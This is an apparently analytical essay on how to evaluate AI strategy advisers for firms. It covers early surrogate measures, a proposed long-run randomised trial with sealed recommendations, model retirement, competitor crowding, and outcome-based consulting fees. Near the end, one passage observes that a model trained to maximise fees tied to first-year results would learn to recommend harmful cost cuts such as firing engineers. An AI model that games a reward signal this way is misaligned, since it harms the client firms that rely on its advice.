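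An index can also be wrong when the advice works entirely through the early measure. Well-managed firms tend to have high margins in both the first and the fifth year. If good management accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8, an adviser that raises first-year margin by 5 points without improving management will raise fifth-year margin by 2.5 points, not the 4 the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such hidden common causes make an index too optimistic. They can also produce a surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measure but harms the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for hidden common causes, though any such method needs its own assumptions.

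Online companies have seen short-term results reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In one experiment, for a random group of users, Facebook turned off parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Facebook also sent some users fewer, more relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but a year later they were spending more time there than the control group.

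The experts nevertheless thought that reversals were rare and that published accounts exaggerate how often they happen because reversals make better stories. The early effect usually has the same sign as the long-run effect but a different size. In an experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

It is unclear how far this applies to strategy. The experts said reversals are more likely in some cases, including price changes and aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and strategic advice often recommends one of these. They also warned that a simple early measure may work poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one.

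### Early measures for strategy

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have correctly predicted the results of past long-run studies. Nobody appears to have built such a library for strategic decisions, so choosing early measures still requires judgment. Three candidates are practices adopted, options tested and customers retained.

An evaluator can count the practices a firm has adopted within months, as researchers did in the Indian mills. For example, a firm might start comparing every large investment with at least two alternatives, or checking its forecasts each quarter. The count is a reasonable measure for advice on running a factory but much weaker for a single choice of market, since a firm can follow every good practice and still choose the wrong country. Adoption can also fall while the benefits last, as it did when the Indian firms dropped some of their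 new practices but kept their estimated gains in labour productivity.

Testing options is closer to the purpose of strategic advice. Suppose the pump maker could run a perfectly reliable test of foreign demand before building its plant. It would build if the test showed a good market, which has a 70% chance, and otherwise stay at home. Its expected profit would be 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 20 = €24.2 million, compared with €22.7 million if it built without a test, so the test would be worth up to €1.5 million. A real test would be worth less, because a small trial through a distributor can mislead and rivals may enter in the meantime.

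Some tests are far more useful than others, however, and an adviser could raise the count by recommending cheap tests of things the managers already know. Manchuliantsau's RouteCast method for ranking strategies picks the step in a plan where uncertainty multiplied by stakes is highest. For the pump maker, that step might be getting foreign customers to switch suppliers. An evaluator could count only tests of steps that the adviser had marked as critical before the firm acted. Manchuliantsau has not yet shown that choosing tests this way improves decisions.

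Customer retention has a more direct link to money. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) built an index to decide which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing approach. The same early data can therefore be more useful in an index than as a direct target. Retention takes longer to measure in a trade like pumps, where a customer may buy every few years, and it can't show whether a firm entering a new country will find customers there.

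Any early measure also becomes less reliable once advisers try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If it starts sending notifications every seventh day, more users will be active after seven days, but not necessarily after 60. The workshop's experts generally agreed that an index works well only for changes of the same kind as those it was fitted on. An index fitted on firms that cut costs could therefore give misleading results for firms that enter new markets.

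None of these measures helps much when the advice is to stay in the domestic market, because the firm then has no new practices or foreign customers to count.

### A long-run trial

The experts at the workshop concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. No trial of advice from a large language model can have five-year results yet, since the Kenyan trial took place only in 2023. The design below is a proposal, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

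| Part of the trial | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|
| Assign access to an AI adviser by lot | Done with 640 small businesses in Kenya, for about two and a half months |
| Store forecasts before knowing the results | Done for Kickstarter projects, and in a small test on past start-ups by Manchuliantsau |
| Follow firms for years through official records | Done for human consulting, in the Colombian trial and by Bijnens and colleagues in Belgium |
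| Store a sealed recommendation for comparison firms | Proposed |
| Combine all of these for strategic decisions | Proposed |

The evaluator would recruit firms that are about to make a strategic choice and ask the managers what they would do without the adviser. Each firm would supply its accounts and agree to let the evaluator follow its tax records. The adviser would then write a recommendation for every firm, including those that will never see it. The evaluator would store all the recommendations before drawing lots to decide which firms receive theirs.

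Each stored recommendation should include forecasts for the rejected options as well as the recommended one. Manchuliantsau's format is a useful model because it breaks a strategy into steps and gives each one a probability, a cost, a threshold for success and a condition for giving up. For the pump maker, one step might be to sign three foreign customers within 18 months, with a 60% chance of success. The evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the text does, so that anyone can later check that the vendor has not altered its forecasts.

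An AI model can cheaply write sealed recommendations for the comparison firms, which would be a waste of money with human consultants, and having them makes the trial much more efficient. Suppose the adviser disagrees with the managers' own plan at 30% of firms. The advice will probably change little at the other 70%, so including them would dilute the effect. The evaluator can leave them out without introducing selection bias because the disagreements were recorded before the lottery. To detect a 3.6% productivity gain, the earlier calculation required 34,000 firms per group if only 30% acted on the advice. Screening 10,000 firms per group and following the 3,000 where the adviser disagreed would be enough, provided that all the firms given the advice accept it.

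In practice many won't, so the true requirement is higher. Managers may also misstate their plans, and advice that agrees with a plan might still help by getting it past the board. To check, an evaluator should follow a smaller sample of the firms whose plans agreed with the advice. The sealed recommendations also raise an ethical problem. If the adviser concludes that a comparison firm is heading for bankruptcy, the evaluator should probably pass on the warning, even though this removes the firm from the comparison.

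Official records are a cheap way to track thousands of firms, including those that stop answering surveys. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* found that researchers had followed relatively few randomised trials over the long run, and recommended using such records as one remedy. But the records have gaps that matter for strategy. A tax return in the pump maker's home country might omit the profits of its foreign plant, so the evaluator would need the whole group's accounts. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count firms that close or are bought by a competitor.

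Evaluators should also fix the date of the main measurement in advance. In Belgium, the gain in output per worker grew over five years while profit margins dipped at first, so an evaluator who chose the date afterwards could make the result look better or worse.

The trial would also help in judging early indicators, because after five years the evaluator could check whether an index based on the first year would have led to the right conclusion. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments can test such an index, but that fitting one using only experiments requires at least as many experiments as the index has measures.

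### Models that retire before the results arrive

The vendor may have withdrawn the model that gave the advice by the time the results are known. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4 in 2023, and three years later Bansal and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra. A buyer may not learn much about the model on sale from a finding that a five-year-old model raised profits by 3%.

One response is to test the service instead of the model. Firms in the trial would keep their access for five years, and the vendor would update the adviser as usual. Many clients will use AI advice this way, but the result would be an average over several models. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty at online companies, where engineers keep improving a feature during a long experiment, and list it among the field's unsolved problems. Alternatively, the evaluator can freeze one version of the model. This is easiest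 with an open model, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

The evaluator can also give a new model the same accounts and count how often it makes the same recommendation as the old one. Suppose the two agree at 80% of firms, and at those firms the lottery showed that the advice raised margins by 3 points. For the other 20% the new model's effect is unknown, but say it lies between −5 and +5 points. The new model's average effect is then between

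0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 points

This works only if the new model has no information about what happened afterwards and firms would find it as persuasive as the old one. A model that gives the same recommendation with better reasons might get more boards to act. The range widens as the two models agree less, and runs from −1 to 4 points if they agree at only half of the firms.

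### Competitors with the same adviser

A trial that gives the adviser to a few firms in an industry can overstate its value, because a new market will be more crowded once their rivals have the adviser too.

The evaluator can measure this by varying the share of firms that receive the adviser across industries. The evaluator would randomly assign each industry a share of 0%, 20% or 80%, then randomly choose which of its firms receive the adviser. The profits below are invented.

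| Share of firms with the adviser | Average profit with it | Average profit without it | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | €20.0 million | €20.0 million |
| 20% | €23.0 million | €19.5 million | €20.2 million |
| 80% | €20.5 million | €18.0 million | €20.0 million |

At 20% adoption, advised firms earn €3.5 million more than their rivals, but €0.5 million of that gap comes from business the rivals have lost. At 80% adoption, the industry gains nothing overall. Each firm still has good reason to use the adviser, because a firm without it earns €2.5 million less than one with it. A vendor could truthfully advertise that gap even though its clients together are no better off than before AI. If customers pay lower prices as a result, they receive the gain, and a study of profits alone would miss it.

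Such a trial needs many industries, and more firms than a trial that assigns firms individually. The evaluator can get an early warning with less effort by counting how many direct rivals received the same advice in the stored recommendations. If the adviser sends ten pump makers to six different countries, crowding is less of a concern. Romasanta and colleagues got fashionable answers from models, which is a reason to check. Neely reports that Moshtagi and Kapoor expect advantage to shift to implementation once rivals can buy the same analysis. A trial could also test this by examining whether advised firms with a good record of carrying out projects gain more than other advised firms.

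### Comparison firms with other AI tools

The comparison firms will not go without AI for five years. Their managers can ask a general chatbot the same question, as some of the control group in Kenya may have done.

Suppose the adviser raises profit by 5%, a general chatbot raises it by 3%, and 60% of the comparison firms use a chatbot. The comparison group then gains an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8%, so the measured effect of the adviser will be only 3.2%. Detecting this smaller effect will take about 2.4 times as many firms as it would if none of the comparison firms used a chatbot. The share using one may also grow from 60% to nearly 100% during the trial.

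The 3.2% figure may be the right one for a buyer like the pump maker, which already has access to a chatbot and wants to know what a specialised adviser would add. Measuring the total value of AI advice requires a comparison with firms that use none. Those firms will become rare and atypical, so a trial that starts soon has an advantage. The evaluator should at least ask both groups every few months which tools they use and for which decisions, since people are unlikely to remember five years later.

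### The advantage of scale

An AI adviser does, however, make a trial of this size affordable for the first time. The consulting in the Indian mills cost about $250,000 per firm, so advising 3,000 firms at that price would cost $750 million. If an AI adviser costs €1,000 per firm to run and support, advising the same number of firms would cost €3 million, and sealed recommendations for the comparison firms would add little to the bill. Recruiting the firms and collecting their accounts would probably cost more than the advice.

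A vendor that can't admit all its applicants at once could also save on recruitment for a trial by choosing among them at random. But the firms not chosen would need to wait years for access, and many would buy from a competitor. Early applicants may be more enthusiastic about AI than the average firm, so the trial's result would apply best to other early customers.

Three thousand reports from one model can all contain the same mistake, such as too much optimism about foreign plants. The trial would measure the harm from that mistake accurately, but only after giving the bad advice to 3,000 firms. A sensible trial would start with a few hundred firms and stop if many of them got into trouble.

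### Fees tied to results

Clients could avoid much of this work if they paid advisers only for good results. According to the Miami Herald, the head of McKinsey's British business said in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global fees depended on outcomes. The client and the consultant agree on a goal, such as higher revenue or lower costs, and the fee depends on whether the client reaches it, though the client usually still pays some fixed amount.

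McKinsey is extending the approach to AI projects. It has launched the Amazon McKinsey Group with Amazon's cloud business, and TechInformed reports that the group intends to tie its commercial terms directly to outcomes and aims for an impact of over $1 billion. A similar venture with Google Cloud offers what McKinsey calls "outcome-based models". In these projects the consultants stay to introduce AI and reorganise the company around it, which is very different from delivering a 30-page report on a foreign market.

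Fees tied to results are rare elsewhere. The Chinese article *方法论没有死，价格死了* (李, 2026), whose title means roughly "The method isn't dead, the price is", collects several surveys. The trade association TSIA found that these fees made up 3% of professional services revenue on average, and that more than half of providers had none. HFS Research found that 76% of corporate buyers were open to paying for results or sharing gains, but only 5% had signed such a contract. Another survey found that 3.8% of 80 companies selling AI agents charged purely by results. These figures cover different kinds of provider from McKinsey, and the surveys may differ on whether a contract with a small bonus counts as "tied to outcomes".

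Measurement problems probably explain the gap between interest and contracts. TSIA also found that fewer than 10% of providers record how the client was doing before the project starts. Without that baseline, the two sides can't agree on how much changed, let alone how much of the change the adviser caused. TSIA's Thomas Lah suggests that providers avoid results-based fees unless they know what the work will cost them, can agree with the client on what counts as finished, and know what the client spends on the problem today. The pump maker's adviser would struggle to agree on what counts as finished, since a foreign plant never clearly is.

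A fee based on an early result rewards the adviser for improving that result. In the cost-cutting example above, the pump maker has sales of €80 million, so a first-year gain of five points of margin is worth €4 million. An adviser paid 10% of that gain would earn €400,000. By the fifth year, the advice is costing the firm €1.6 million a year, but the adviser has already been paid. A vendor that trained its model to maximise such fees would get a model that recommends cutting engineers, even if nobody intended it.

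Waiting five years to pay the adviser would fix the timing, but the adviser could still gain from recommending a plant that the firm shouldn't build. Suppose it gets 5% of any profit above the €20 million that the pump maker would earn at home, and loses nothing if the plant fails. If the chance of success is only 40%, the expected profit from building is 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 15 = €19.4 million, so the firm should stay at home. But the adviser expects to earn 0.4 × 5% × €6 million = €120,000 if the firm builds and nothing if it doesn't.

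The incentive disappears if the adviser also pays 5% of any loss, because its expected fee for the bad bet is then −€30,000. But few advisers would accept those terms, and they would also need a fixed fee to make honest advice worth giving. The €20 million also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the plant, which nobody can observe once it is open, so the adviser and client both have reason to dispute it. An adviser can also profit from such a contract just by choosing clients whose profits were about to rise.

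One clear benefit of results-based fees for the client is that they give the adviser a reason to stay and help with implementation, which the Indian trial suggests can matter more than the recommendation. 李 points out that clients must give up some control in return, since an adviser whose pay depends on the plant will want a say in who runs it. If an adviser accepts such a fee, that is also mild evidence of confidence, though a large firm with many clients can afford to risk its fee on a few.

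The lottery could provide a fairer basis for payment. A vendor might advise 1,000 firms chosen at random from 2,000 and receive 5% of the difference in average profit between the two groups for each firm it advised. It would earn nothing extra from a general boom, which would raise profits in both groups, or from picking promising clients. If the advice adds €1 million per firm on average and five-year profits have a standard deviation of €10 million, the expected fee is €50,000 per firm, with a standard error of about €22,000. The vendor would have to wait five years for a payment that might be half or double what it had earned, so it would probably want part of the money in advance.
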